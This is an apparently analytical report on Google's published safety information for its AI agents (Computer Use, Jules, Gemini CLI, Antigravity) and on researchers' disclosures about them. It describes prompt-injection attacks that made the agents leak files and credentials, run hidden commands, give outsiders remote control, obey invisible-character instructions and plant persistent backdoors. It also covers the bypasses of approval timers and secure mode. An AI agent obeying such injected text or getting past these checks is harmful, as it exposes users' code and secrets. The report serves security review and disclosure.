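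Developers can also switch off some of the policies. In Google's example, a developer disables the policy on data modification for an agent that archives old log files. Google says that policy also covers data sharing and the deletion of stored data, so a developer who wants fewer interruptions while moving logs gives up more protection than the task requires. On 25 June, according to Tech Dev Notes, Google added a note that disabling a policy does not guarantee an end to confirmation requests, and that applications must still handle them. It also renamed the setting from "overrides" to the clearer "disabled safety policies".

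The injection detector scans each screenshot for hidden instructions and blocks the action if it finds any. It is the only safeguard in the guide that Google runs specifically against the attack described in the card. It is off by default, as it was in June in *Computer Use model and tool*, Google Cloud's guide for its customers. Google may have had good reasons, such as cost, delay or false alarms that stop legitimate tasks. Without published rates of detection and false alarms, developers have to guess whether turning it on is worthwhile.

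The Next Web correctly reported that the detector was opt-in. It said the same of the confirmation safeguard, but the later guide suggests otherwise, since it describes the confirmation policies as built in and explains how to disable them. The confusion is understandable because Quiros had introduced both as "optional enterprise safeguard systems".

Google's explanation of the risks became worse. In May, it gave the example of an agent that is sent to buy a Pixel phone and is offered a free one for completing a survey, and admitted there was "some chance that the model will complete the survey". It also warned that misreading a page could lead to data exfiltration. By October, Google had replaced these passages with a one-sentence warning that the model might encounter untrusted content or make errors. That is true of every agent and gives developers little idea of what could go wrong.

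The sample code for confirmations also got worse, which matters because this safeguard relies heavily on outside developers. The May version asked the user a yes-or-no question and waited for an answer. The October version prints a message that confirmation is required and then returns "CONTINUE", with a comment that the alternative is "TERMINATE". An experienced developer will see that this is a placeholder, but one who pastes it in unchanged will have an agent that says a purchase needs confirmation, approves it without waiting and tells Google that the user agreed.

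### Computer use in later model cards

Google began moving computer use into its general models before the launch of 24 June 2026. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, a page last updated in April, notes that the Gemini 3 Pro and Flash models already had the tool built in. Developers who wanted safety information then had to look in those models' model cards, where computer use is one ability among many.

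Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the card for the model that Quiros announced, came out in May, a month before the tool. It reports a score of 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks. The Next Web complained that Google had published no new scores comparing the built-in tool with the standalone model. The complaint is partly fair, since the older model had no desktop score to compare. But the card shows that Google was measuring computer use, at least as a skill.

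The model card's safety results compare the model with Gemini 3 Flash on whether it produces text that violates Google's policies, on the tone of its refusals, and on how often it refuses without good reason. The excerpted results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* use the same categories. A model could score perfectly on all of them and still forward a salary spreadsheet to a stranger, because doing so doesn't require writing anything that violates the policies.

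Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is stronger evidence of a gap because it appeared in August, after Google had claimed to train 3.5 Flash against injection on screens, and could have reported what such training achieved. The card reports a score of 47.9% on OSWorld-2.0, up from 33.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, along with the usual changes in content safety and results on severe risks under the Frontier Safety Framework. It gives no figures for injections through a screenshot, missed confirmations or harmful clicks. Specialist teams looked for problems outside Google's strict policies and found "no egregious concerns". They may have tried to hijack the model as it operated a computer, but the card doesn't describe any such attempts.

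The cards also refer readers to one another. Someone who wants the full known limitations of 3.7 Flash has to go from its card to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, then to the 3.5 Flash card, and then to the Gemini 3 Flash card. This avoids repetition when little has changed between models, but it works badly for computer use, where Google has added desktop control over these releases.

These findings are limited to the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, also lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, updated on 2 September 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October. Google's guide recommends 3.8 Flash for computer use and calls 4 Argon the company's most capable model, so their cards are the natural place to look for newer results.

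### Answers to the seven questions

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use card | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash cards |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The October 2025 model and some of Google's safeguards around it; no finished agent | The general models; computer use appears as a benchmark score |
| Risks named | Prompt injection, mistaken actions, harmful or sensitive output | Mainly harmful content and severe risks; nothing specific to computer use |
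| Safeguards described | Training on high-stakes actions, monitoring of actions, confirmation, blocked sites, content filters | General safeguards; none specific to computer use |
| What Google tested | Task completion; four kinds of safety work, named without results | Task completion, content safety, tone, refusals, severe risks |
| Results in numbers | Capability only | Capability and changes in content safety; none on injection or confirmation |
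| Outside checks | Browserbase and the Online-Mind2Web organisers, on capability | None described for the safety of computer use |
| Timing | Same day as the launch | May 2026, a month before Google announced the tool for 3.5 Flash; August 2026 for 3.7 Flash |

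## Jules and Gemini CLI

Jules and Gemini CLI are coding agents that can read a project, edit its files and run commands. Jules works on Google's cloud machines while the user does something else, and Gemini CLI runs in a terminal on the user's own computer. Google wrote the scaffold for both, which it did not do for Computer Use, so it could test each agent as a whole. Google's pages on Jules explain fairly well how the agent works, but the only test result they include is about failed tasks. Most of the public evidence on how Jules handles an attack comes from one outside researcher.

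### Who has to contain the damage

Jules starts each task on a fresh virtual machine, according to Google's Jules *FAQ*. It copies the user's code from GitHub, a site where developers store and share projects, and installs the other software the project needs. After changing the code and running tests, it can open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the project's main version. A bad command may damage the virtual machine, but it doesn't run on the user's laptop, and the next task gets a new machine.

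The source code Jules takes into that machine needs protection, as do any passwords or keys that come with it. A misled agent could send these to a stranger or write a backdoor into the code it returns. The user may catch the backdoor by reading the pull request before merging it, but this doesn't help with code that has already left the machine.

Gemini CLI has no such separation unless it runs in a sandbox. Without one, its commands can access anything the user's account can, which on a developer's laptop may include other clients' projects and saved logins for the company's servers. A mistaken deletion can destroy the only copy of something. However, the user owns the machine and can decide how to restrict the agent.

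With Jules, Google makes that decision, since it runs the machine and sets the network rules. Yet it tells users in the FAQ, "You are responsible for the code you run." That seems fair if a developer chose to install a dubious package, but it is harder to accept for outgoing connections, because Google describes no setting in the FAQ for restricting them.

Gemini CLI can also run unattended. The Decoder's *Google launches AI coding agents Jules and Gemini CLI for GitHub Actions* describes a version that works in the background, as Jules does, inside GitHub's automation service and responds to new issues and pull requests. On many public projects, anyone can post an issue, which is a bug report or request, so the agent reads text from strangers. Google says the agent logs its activity, which helps with review afterwards, but nobody is watching when it starts.

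### Plans that approve themselves

Before Jules writes any code, it shows the user a plan with its steps and assumptions, which the user can question, change or approve. This is the main human check in Jules, and it comes at a sensible point because reading a plan takes less time than reading finished code.

But if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan, "so there is no need to babysit", according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Google doesn't give the timer's length there. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, timed it at 20 or 30 seconds in May 2025 (his posts differ) and later at two minutes.

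Two minutes is enough time to review one plan if the user is already watching. But Google marketed Jules as a tool that could work unattended, and according to ITPro's *Google's new Jules coding agent is free to use for anyone*, subscribers to the most expensive tier could run 60 tasks at once. If 60 plans arrived together, the user would have two seconds on average to review each one before the timer ran out.

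Rehberger also found that Jules proposed a plan only at the start of a session. When a user added another task to the same conversation, Jules used its tools without asking for approval again. So a developer could approve a harmless first plan and get no chance to approve a later, riskier task.

Google then removed more of the occasions when a person would be present. In June 2025 it let users start a task by labeling a GitHub issue. In December it added scheduled tasks, which run nightly or weekly and open pull requests by themselves. *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026), a February update, describes a change to how Jules handles the automated checks that many projects run on each proposed change. If a check fails on a pull request that Jules opened, Jules now reads the error, writes a fix and resubmits without anyone's involvement.

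Each of these is a reasonable convenience, and none of them merges code into the main version. A careful team still reads the pull request, but the reviewer now has to do most of the checking. The same February update made part of that job harder by letting users have Jules's work appear on GitHub under their name alone. Google's reason was that developers wanted credit for work they had initiated. A colleague reviewing that code couldn't tell from the author's name that an agent wrote it, and might read it with less suspicion.

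Users can see much of what Jules does. Google's *Reviewing code changes* describes a live feed of completed steps, outputs and errors, next to a view of every edited file. Programmers who use Jules's API can also retrieve a permanent record of each session. These records would help in investigating an incident if someone had a reason to check them.

### Secrets and the open internet

Google advises users in the FAQ not to put secrets, such as keys and access tokens, in a repository that Jules will read. This is standard advice for any repository, and it matters more with an agent that has internet access.

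Many projects won't run without some secrets, however. *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (October 2025) introduced a way to supply them. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers commonly use them for passwords and keys. Google suggested them for "interacting with different services", which usually requires a key. The user attaches the variables to a repository and decides for each task whether Jules may have them. This protects the keys during tasks that don't need them, such as correcting spelling. Once a task begins, though, Jules keeps the variables until it ends, and the user cannot withdraw them. A key needed only for a test at the end of a task is therefore also available to Jules while it reads web pages at the start.

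Google was much stricter about connections to named services. In February 2026 it let Jules use MCP servers, which give an agent access to outside tools through a common standard, but only for six services. According to Releasebot's *Jules Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's announcements, Google wanted to check that each service handled data properly and requested only the permissions it needed, because Jules works in an environment connected to users' repositories. That reasoning is sound, but it applies at least as well to the rest of the internet. Rehberger had found in 2025 that Jules's machine could connect to any outside address, and none of the release notes from December 2025 to February 2026 announces a limit.

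Google states in the FAQ that it does not train models on the contents of private repositories. The answer doesn't cover public ones. It also covers only what Google does with the code, though a user who reads "Privacy is a core principle for Jules" might take it as reassurance about theft as well.

The FAQ is undated and still calls Jules a public beta, though the beta ended on 6 August 2025. It never mentions prompt injection by name. Google comes close when it recommends reviewing a project's "non-code components" and points out that Jules, as a language model, operates on those files too. Many developers probably won't understand from this why a text file could be dangerous, though a security specialist will, and Google could have explained it in one more sentence.

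### What the critic checks

Google added a second AI reviewer to Jules in August 2025, two days after the beta ended. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025) describe this critic in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*. After Jules writes a set of changes, the critic reads them and their description in a single pass and flags problems without fixing them. Jules then revises the code, and the critic can review it again until it finds no more problems. The user sees the result only after this review ends.

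Korevec and colleagues give three example problems: a logic error that the existing tests miss, a required field that the code silently drops, and a needlessly slow method. A reviewer that catches these is useful. They also list "stronger security" among their goals, and the critic plausibly notices insecure code sometimes. They publish no test results for any of this, and they still tell users to review the code carefully.

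Even an excellent critic of this kind would not address the main risks of an agent, because it examines only the code that Jules proposes to hand over. If Jules sends a private file to a stranger while working, that code may still be flawless and show no trace of the theft. The critic also starts too late, after Jules has written the changes and probably run them.

A backdoor would at least be visible to the critic in the code, but it can be well written and pass every test. To flag it, the critic has to check whether the user wanted the function, which requires distinguishing the user's instructions from others. If a stranger's instruction is already in the task description, the extra function will look like part of the task. Google's *Improved Jules Critic* (September 2025) announced that users could watch the critic's reasoning as it worked and that the critic took more context into account.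 Google presented the added context as a way to find more bugs and logic flaws.

Google's later *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes something closer to a safety measure. A second agent reviews plans that no person will approve, before Jules acts on them. This is a good point for a review because a malicious step in the plan would be visible. Google reports that the critic cut the rate of failed tasks by 9.5%, but gives neither the original rate nor the number of tasks. If the reduction is relative, a failure rate of 20% would have fallen to about 18.1%.

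This is the only measured effect of a check that Google reports in its announcements about the two critics, and it concerns reliability rather than safety. A task in which Jules fixes the bug and also leaks the source code would count as a success. To test safety, Google would have to plant hostile instructions in repositories and count how often the planning critic stopped the resulting plan. Google may have done so, but the announcement doesn't report such a count.

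### What Johann Rehberger reported

Google launched the public beta of Jules on 19 May 2025. Two days later, Rehberger reported to Google that indirect prompt injection could make Jules leak data. He published the findings in August in the Embrace The Red post *Google Jules*, followed by two more posts.

Rehberger's first finding was data exfiltration. He found more than one way that text Jules read while working, for example in a GitHub issue, could cause it to send a file from its machine to an outside server. Worse for users, the leak could be over before Jules had proposed a plan, so they had no chance to reject it. Rehberger still liked plan approval as a design and thought it could help against other attacks.

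The second finding was more severe. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* showed that injected instructions could give an outsider remote control of the virtual machine. This time the harmful steps appeared in the plan, but the plan was approved automatically when the timer ran out. Using a fresh virtual machine for every task should limit how long an intruder can stay, but it doesn't protect the code and keys already on the machine.

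Rehberger reported a third weakness on 26 May. Gemini models could read and obey instructions written in invisible characters, so a developer could see only a harmless request in an issue and unknowingly pass a hidden one to Jules. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, someone first reported the models' behaviour to Google on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. The problem worsened with Gemini 2.5, which followed hidden instructions much more often. Rehberger demonstrated it in Jules again on 15 August 2025.

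By then Jules was a finished product with paid plans. Rehberger wrote that Google had not entirely fixed the data leaks, as far as he could tell, and had not fixed the problem with invisible instructions. Google had asked to see his drafts, and he sent them about a week before publication. When he published, Google had not told him the status of any fixes, and his posts have no later update.

The approval timer did get longer in those three months. This gives an attentive user a better chance to read a plan, but it has no effect on a leak that happens before the plan exists. Google's *Changelog* (2025) for May to 22 August has entries on web search, larger disks and the critic, but none on the weaknesses Rehberger reported. The notes for the following winter don't mention them either. Google's *Building with Gemini 3 in Jules* says the handling of Git, the system that tracks versions of the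 code, had become "safer and less surprising", which is too vague to connect with any of these reports.

None of this proves that the weaknesses remain, because Google could have fixed them without announcing it at any time after August 2025, as companies often do. Jules runs on Google's servers, so users have no version number to look up and no code to inspect. Rehberger had to keep attacking the product to find out whether the weaknesses were still there.

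Rehberger's evidence has limits. He showed that the attacks were possible in tests he set up himself, but he did not measure how often they worked, and his posts report no real victims. He noted that Jules sometimes missed the invisible text. Jules was also not the only agent affected. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists it among Rehberger's findings from the same month, along with Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Still, Rehberger pointed out that OpenAI's Codex already restricted internet access by default, so Google had a working example of a safer default in a competing product. Blocking all access would arguably make an agent a worse programmer because it could not download packages, but a list of permitted sites would have allowed most downloads.

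### The Gemini CLI flaw and its fix

Gemini CLI also had a serious flaw, which the security company Tracebit discovered within weeks of the tool's release in June 2025. The tool could run hidden commands that copied data from the user's computer to an outside party. This defeated the approval step, because users could not refuse commands they didn't see.

According to SC World, Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June through Google's programme for outside bug hunters, and Google fixed it on 25 July in version 0.1.14. ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool could’ve allowed hackers* reports that the tool now shows the commands it is trying to run and needs the user's explicit approval for anything suspicious.

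The fix restores the approval step but does not make the model better at ignoring hostile text, so a user who approves commands without reading them is about as exposed as before. The fix also depends on the tool recognising what is suspicious, and neither ITPro nor SC World reports how often it does.

Google handled this disclosure better than Rehberger's, at least in public. Users could find out about the flaw, which version fixed it and whether they had that version. This is partly because the Gemini CLI flaw was an ordinary software bug with a definite fix, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. But Rehberger considered one of the leaks in Jules easy to fix, so difficulty can't explain all of the difference.

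### Sandboxing as the user's choice

Google responded to the Gemini CLI flaw by saying its security model is "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing". The tool works with Docker and Podman, two programs that run software in isolated containers, and with Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. Google also supplies ready-made containers. Users who choose not to use a sandbox see a red warning throughout the session.

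The sandbox is therefore optional, even though it is central to the design. There are good reasons for this, since a developer may want the agent to work with several projects at once or use a program that a container doesn't include. The red warning is accurate, and it's better than showing no warning, as many tools do. But users stop noticing a constant warning after a day or two, and it doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

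Even inside a container, a misled agent with internet access can send out the project it is working on, much as Rehberger made Jules do.

Brethof AI, a small review site, tested Gemini CLI version 0.64.0 in October 2026. Its *Gemini CLI review* found that checkpoints, which save earlier states of the files so that the user can undo the agent's changes, were off by default. They would be most useful to a beginner who has never heard of them. The review also found that the tool sends usage statistics to Google by default.

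Because Gemini CLI is open source, outsiders can read the code that controls when it asks for approval and compare versions to see what a fix changed. Lyalin and Mullen put the number of contributors in the hundreds. A company can also check Google's description of the safeguards against the software, which nobody outside Google can do with Jules. Open code doesn't guarantee, however, that anyone finds a flaw before an attacker does.

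### Which model card applies

Google's FAQ and its guide to reviewing plans do not mention a model card or system card for Jules, so a reader looking for one has to start with the agent's underlying model. That model was Gemini 2.5 Pro until 30 January 2026, when Google replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash for all users. The content-safety results in the Gemini 3 Flash model card are somewhat useful for judging whether Jules might write something offensive in a comment.

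The model cards don't help with the timer, the network rules or the order in which Jules reads an issue and proposes a plan, because Google built all of those features outside the model. Two of Rehberger's three findings depended heavily on those features. The third, about invisible text, came from the model itself, and a model card could report that kind of weakness.

For Gemini CLI the relevant card depends on the model in use, and Google promises its business customers access to the latest ones.

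### Answers to the seven questions

The Gemini CLI column covers Google's statement on the 2025 flaw and press reports of the fix. The tool's code repository has its own documentation.

| Question | Jules | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Jules itself; the FAQ is undated and still describes a beta | The tool itself; version 0.1.14 for the fix |
| Risks named | Exposed secrets, vulnerable software, harmful packages and commands; the FAQ does not name prompt injection | Running without a sandbox |
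| Safeguards described | Fresh virtual machine, plan approval, two critics, activity feed, vetted MCP servers | Optional sandbox, red warning, display of commands, approval of suspicious ones |
| What Google tested | The planning critic's effect on failed tasks | No tests described in the statement |
| Results in numbers | 9.5% fewer failed tasks; no safety figure in the FAQ or the critic announcements | None in the statement |
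| Outside checks | Rehberger, on his own initiative | Tracebit, through Google's bug programme |
| Timing | Critic announced two days after the beta ended; FAQ undated | Fix four weeks after Tracebit's report |

### Two products on the way out

Google has announced that it is winding down Jules in favour of Antigravity, its newer platform for coding agents, so the GitHub activity of October 2026 comes from a product that is being phased out. TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* reports that existing projects will become read-only on 11 November 2027. TechRadar is the only source for that date, and Metro Libre's *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* describes a gradual closure without giving one.

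Users can export their Jules data to a folder on their computer. The export includes environment variables, so anyone who stored keys in them should keep the folder confidential and consider replacing the keys after they stop using Jules.

When Google announced that it was closing Jules, it went back to calling it an "experiment" in how such agents can help developers. Google had called Project Mariner a research prototype throughout, but it dropped the beta label from Jules in August 2025 and sold higher task limits. A customer who paid between then and the closing announcement had no reason to think of Jules as a trial. Google says that what it learned will go into Antigravity, and it would be useful to know whether that covers the weaknesses Rehberger reported.

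Google announced that only users with a business licence or a paid API key would keep access to Gemini CLI. Brethof AI still got the tool working with a free key in October, but a single task used up the day's allowance for the Flash model.

Google directs individual users to Antigravity CLI, which it advertises as having built-in terminal sandboxing and credential masking (Google, 2026). On paper, this improves on Gemini CLI's optional sandbox and red warning. But the new tool is proprietary, which FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) criticizes, so individual developers who move to it can no longer read the code behind those protections.

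## Google Antigravity and its published list of known security issues

Antigravity is the coding platform Google is sending users of Jules and Gemini CLI to. Google launched it alongside the Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025, and by 21 November had published a list of its unfixed security problems. Neither Mariner's help page nor the Jules FAQ has a similar list. Google admits in the list that hostile text can make the agent leak files and run commands on the user's computer. But it wrote the list for bug hunters, and ordinary users saw less specific warnings.

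### What the agents can do

An Antigravity agent can edit code, run terminal commands and operate a browser. In its launch post, Google (2025) gives the example of an agent that writes a new feature, starts the application and tests it in the browser, "all without synchronous human intervention". In a separate window, the user can run several agents on different projects at once. Like Gemini CLI, Antigravity runs on the developer's own machine.

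Google has the agents produce "artifacts", such as plans, screenshots and browser recordings, so that the user doesn't have to scroll through a log of every tool call. Artifacts are a convenient way to check whether a new button works, but they are much weaker evidence of what else the agent did, because the agent makes them itself. For example, an agent that has followed a stranger's instruction to copy a password file is unlikely to include a screenshot of that. The launch post doesn't mention security risks.

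Programmers discussing Antigravity on the forum Hacker News applied a rule of thumb from Meta, which says an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrustworthy material, it has access to private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Antigravity's agents can easily have all three. An agent might read a stranger's web page and the developer's passwords in the same session, and have a browser it could use to send the passwords to someone else.

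Some of Antigravity's weaknesses were older than the product. Google built it on code from Windsurf, another AI coding tool, which Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Johann Rehberger, who had also tested Jules, reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. His Embrace The Red article *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that many of them were still present in Antigravity. He had discussed such flaws publicly in August, so Google could have read about them three months before the launch.

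### Warnings at setup and in the terms

Antigravity warned users about data exfiltration when they first opened it. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a post by the security company PromptArmor, reproduces the warning and objects that users are very unlikely to review every action and keep the agent away from sensitive data. Google's setup process made that even less likely by recommending "agent-assisted development", a mode in which the agent decides when a plan or command needs a person's approval. A user could read the warning, click "next" and end up with these settings.

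A second warning appeared when the user opened a folder of code. Antigravity asked whether the user trusted the folder's authors, and warned that the agent might take unsafe actions leading to "data exfiltration or data loss". *Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, examined this step. In Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Antigravity is based, someone who declines can still do most things, but in Antigravity the agent never finished loading. Anyone who wanted to use the product therefore had to click "trust", so the click was almost no evidence that the user had considered the question. The warning also did not mention that an attacker could run programs on the user's computer.

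The terms of use were apparently more candid about the risks. Two days after the launch, *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (Çelebi, 2025) quoted the sentence "Antigravity is known to have certain security limitations" from the terms and reported that they named risks including data exfiltration and unauthorised code execution. The sentence is missing from two surviving copies of the Additional Terms of Service. Neither copy is dated, so Çelebi may have read another version, or the terms screen that users accept during setup.

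Both copies make the user "solely responsible" for what the agents do. The apparently older copy also makes the user responsible for deciding what data the agent may reach and for supervising it in production, where mistakes affect real customers. The apparently newer one keeps all this and extends it to "skills", packages of instructions that Google supplies without any guarantee. Some of this is fair, since only the developer knows whether a project contains customer records, but it is less fair where the product gave the user no chance to supervise. According to Rehberger, Antigravity launched with no approval step for tools that users connected through MCP servers, so an injected instruction could trigger any of them without the user's consent.

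### What the list contained

Google published "Antigravity known issues" on Bug Hunters, its website for people who look for vulnerabilities in its products. The page had two entries, which Mindgard quotes at length.

The first issue was data exfiltration through indirect prompt injection. Google said untrusted text, in source code or elsewhere, could lead the agent to leak files from the computer. It described the agent as cautious with sensitive files but added that "there's no enforcement", which left only the model's judgement to protect them.

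The second entry covered code execution by the same means when the user had let the agent decide which terminal commands to run, or had let it run all of them. Google asked researchers to report such cases if automatic execution was off. Both entries excluded the agent that operates the browser.

For bug hunters, the list is useful mainly because it shows which flaws won't earn a reward, since Google pays only for the first report of a vulnerability. Rewards in Google's AI bug bounty programme go up to $30,000, according to Feedbagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000*, but that maximum doesn't show what an Antigravity flaw would earn. Publishing the list helps researchers avoid unpaid work and reduces the number of duplicate reports Google has to read.

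A problem on the list can still be serious. In a reply quoted in the forum thread *share.google returns HTTP 200 for HEAD but 301 for GET*, which is unrelated to AI, Google's reward team said it focuses on technical flaws that directly endanger the confidentiality or integrity of user data. Both Antigravity entries describe that kind of danger.

The list could also have helped users. A careful developer could infer from the second entry that turning off automatic commands would reduce the risk. The first entry described no equivalent setting, which is a good reason to keep passwords off the machine. But developers had to find the page in a section of a bug hunters' website that Google calls "invalid reports".

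### The first week

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 | Google launches Antigravity; researchers begin reporting flaws, according to Rehberger |
| 19 | Mindgard reports a flaw that leaves a lasting backdoor |
| 21 | Google closes Mindgard's report as already known and links to the list; it reopens the report after Mindgard objects |
| 25 | Mindgard notices that Google has widened the first entry; Mindgard and Rehberger publish, and PromptArmor's findings are in circulation; Google passes Mindgard's report to the product team |

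Rehberger writes that Google started documenting the problems publicly after researchers began to report them. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it. Google linked to the list on 21 November, so the list existed by then, but Google could have published it on launch day.

Google's statements don't establish the order of events. InfoWorld's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity* reports that Google was working on the problem and would post known issues publicly. Analytics Insight's *Google's Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* adds that Google had invited outside researchers to report bugs. Neither article gives a date for the known-issues page. Google told Mindgard "we already know about this issue", but it could have known for months or learned of it from another researcher the day before.

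Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard. This is plausible, because a team that had prepared the list before the launch probably would not have needed to reword it within a week. The alternative is that Google knew about both problems and launched anyway with permissive defaults.

The first version mentioned only Markdown, a simple format for text and images, as a way data could leak. Google then added "tool invocation" and "other means". This made the page more accurate, since Rehberger had demonstrated a leak through one of the agent's tools. Mindgard complained that Google had made the change "in stealth". The complaint has some force because the page also tells researchers which reports are worth submitting. Someone who reported a leak through a tool on 20 November could have found it listed as a known issue five days later. There is no evidence that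 Google refused anyone a reward on this basis, but a dated record of changes would remove the doubt.

### What the researchers found

PromptArmor showed that hidden text on a web page could make Antigravity's agent collect a developer's credentials and private code and send them to an attacker. Two protections failed. One setting was supposed to keep the agent from reading files that the developer had marked as private, but it covered only some of the agent's tools, and the agent used another. The browser also had a list of permitted sites, but Google's default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming data. Both faults are in the scaffold, so Google could correct them without improving the model's ability to recognise hostile text.

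PromptArmor published without first giving Google time to fix the problem, reasoning that Google had already indicated that it knew of such risks. That is an unfortunate effect of announcing known issues. The attack also relied on the browser agent, which the list expressly excluded, so Google might still have welcomed a private report. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, described the list as covering attacks through the browser agent, which conflicts with the wording that Mindgard quotes. Expert readers could evidently misunderstand the list. The harm was probably small in this case, because Rehberger wrote on Hacker News that he had reported the same flaw to Google a week earlier.

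Rehberger's post describes five weaknesses. The most serious allowed an outsider to run commands on the developer's computer. Antigravity relied on the model to judge whether a command was safe, and he got past that judgement with both Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which users can choose instead. Gemini's model card therefore may not cover the model a developer is using. Gemini also obeys instructions written in invisible characters, a weakness he had already found in Jules. He withheld the details of his attacks. He reported that the models' slower "thinking" and planning modes resisted injection better, though not reliably.

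The flaw Mindgard found was the most persistent, because a malicious project could plant a backdoor that ran whenever the user started Antigravity, even with no project open, and that survived uninstalling and reinstalling the program. The user only had to trust the project and send the agent any message. The attack worked even in the strictest mode then available, with automatic commands off and access to files outside the project supposedly forbidden.

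Google first closed this report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Mindgard argues that neither entry on the list covered the flaw, because Antigravity was following a project's rules as designed and no prompt injection took place. That distinction seems too fine, since a stranger wrote those rules and Google's entries refer to untrusted input in source code "or any other processed content". Mindgard's argument about the consequences is stronger, because an entry on leaked data doesn't mention a permanent backdoor. The flaw also worked with automatic commands off, which was the case Google's page asked people to report, so Google had rejected a report it had requested.

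Google's later messages were better. It referred the flaw to the product team and promised to tell Mindgard about any fix, but its initial view was that the flaw was not severe enough for a reward. Mindgard's disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), gives dates for discovery, disclosure and publication but none for a fix. Google may have fixed the flaw since then without Mindgard updating the record.

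### Whether the list was candid

The list was unusually candid for a Google document on agents. The sentence "There's no enforcement" is more useful than anything in Mariner's launch post because it identifies the missing protection. Google also published the list while the problems were still open. By contrast, when Rehberger reported weaknesses in Jules, the product's changelog didn't mention them.

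Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that the underlying problem affects every coding agent with terminal access, not just Google's, and that an agent that must ask about each step is hardly worth having. Willison added that agents are far more useful when they can run the code they write, but that this code can do anything, including read files. If nobody can prevent prompt injection completely, a company that offers such an agent should at least admit it.

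However, this defense covers only some of the issues Google listed. Google chose both the default that let the agent approve its own commands and the list of permitted sites. It could also have required approval for connected tools. Rehberger called the changes needed for a secure default "relatively simple bug fixes" and advised developers to consider other products until Google made them. PromptArmor complained that many AI companies now publish a disclaimer instead of dealing with the cause.

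In one case, Google seems to have treated a description of the problem as an answer to it. According to Willison, a researcher who uses the name P1njc70r reported that Antigravity could leak data through images, and said that Google had flagged the report as "intended behavior". The label presumably meant that the software worked as designed, but if the design allows leaks, that is a reason to change it. Willison also notes that Google said it was working on fixes for the listed issues, so the label may just have been a clumsy category in the reporting system.

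The critics have the better argument about users. Google explained the danger clearly, but in a place where few customers would look, while the trust dialog, which everyone saw, mentioned only lost or stolen data. The two entries are short enough to fit on the setup screen, next to the choice of how much the agent may do without asking. They would also be more informative if they included how often injected text succeeded under each setting, which Google did not give. Rehberger's remark about thinking modes suggests that the differences could be large enough to affect a user's choice.

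### Secure mode and the January flaw

Google later added a stricter setting called secure mode. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026), secure mode runs commands in a sandbox, limits network access and stops the agent from writing code outside the project's folder. For users who turn it on, this addresses much of what the researchers had criticised in November.

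On 6 January 2026 Pillar Security reported a way around secure mode. One of the agent's file-search tools didn't check its input properly, and Antigravity treated the tool as a built-in function that ran before secure mode could examine it. An attacker whose text reached the agent could therefore run code on the computer. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar pointed out that the attack worked in the configuration a security-conscious user would choose to prevent it.

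Google patched the flaw on 28 February, 53 days after the report, and paid Pillar a reward. The public learned of it in April, and the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026), is dated 20 April. This went much better than the exchange with Mindgard. Users relied on a broken safeguard for a long time during those 53 days, but they had a fix well before Pillar's description reached potential attackers. The flaw was also easier to fix, because it came from an ordinary programming error in one tool, which Google could correct without solving prompt injection.

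Another report, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (NDevTK, 2026), soon followed. This collection of findings on several Google products describes how injected text could get past secure mode and execute code by having the agent change a project's configuration. Visual Studio Code's own agent asks the user before it edits such configuration files. The collection lists rewards for several other bugs but neither a reward nor a fix for this one.

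NDevTK also quotes the known-issues page, where Google still asked in March 2026 for reports of issues that occur when automatic commands are off, so the second entry was still on the list four months after the launch. The quotation is too early to show whether Google kept or changed the entry after releasing a new version of the product in May.

Some of Antigravity's flaws had little to do with what the model reads. *The Space Race*, by Magid and Kupchik, describes ways to steal the token that keeps a user logged in and warns that there is no sure way to detect them. A list of known issues that covered only prompt injection would not prepare users for this kind of theft.

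### Stricter advice, looser company defaults

Google changed its advice to new users in 2026. A summary of its setup guide by rkalani1, in *Google Antigravity*, lists four options: secure mode, an "agent-driven" mode in which the agent never asks for review, a custom mode, and "review-driven development", in which the agent requests approval for terminal commands. The last is now the recommended option, and Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* also tells users to choose it. This is close to what Rehberger had asked for, and is probably the most important improvement in the record, because most people accept whatever a setup screen recommends.

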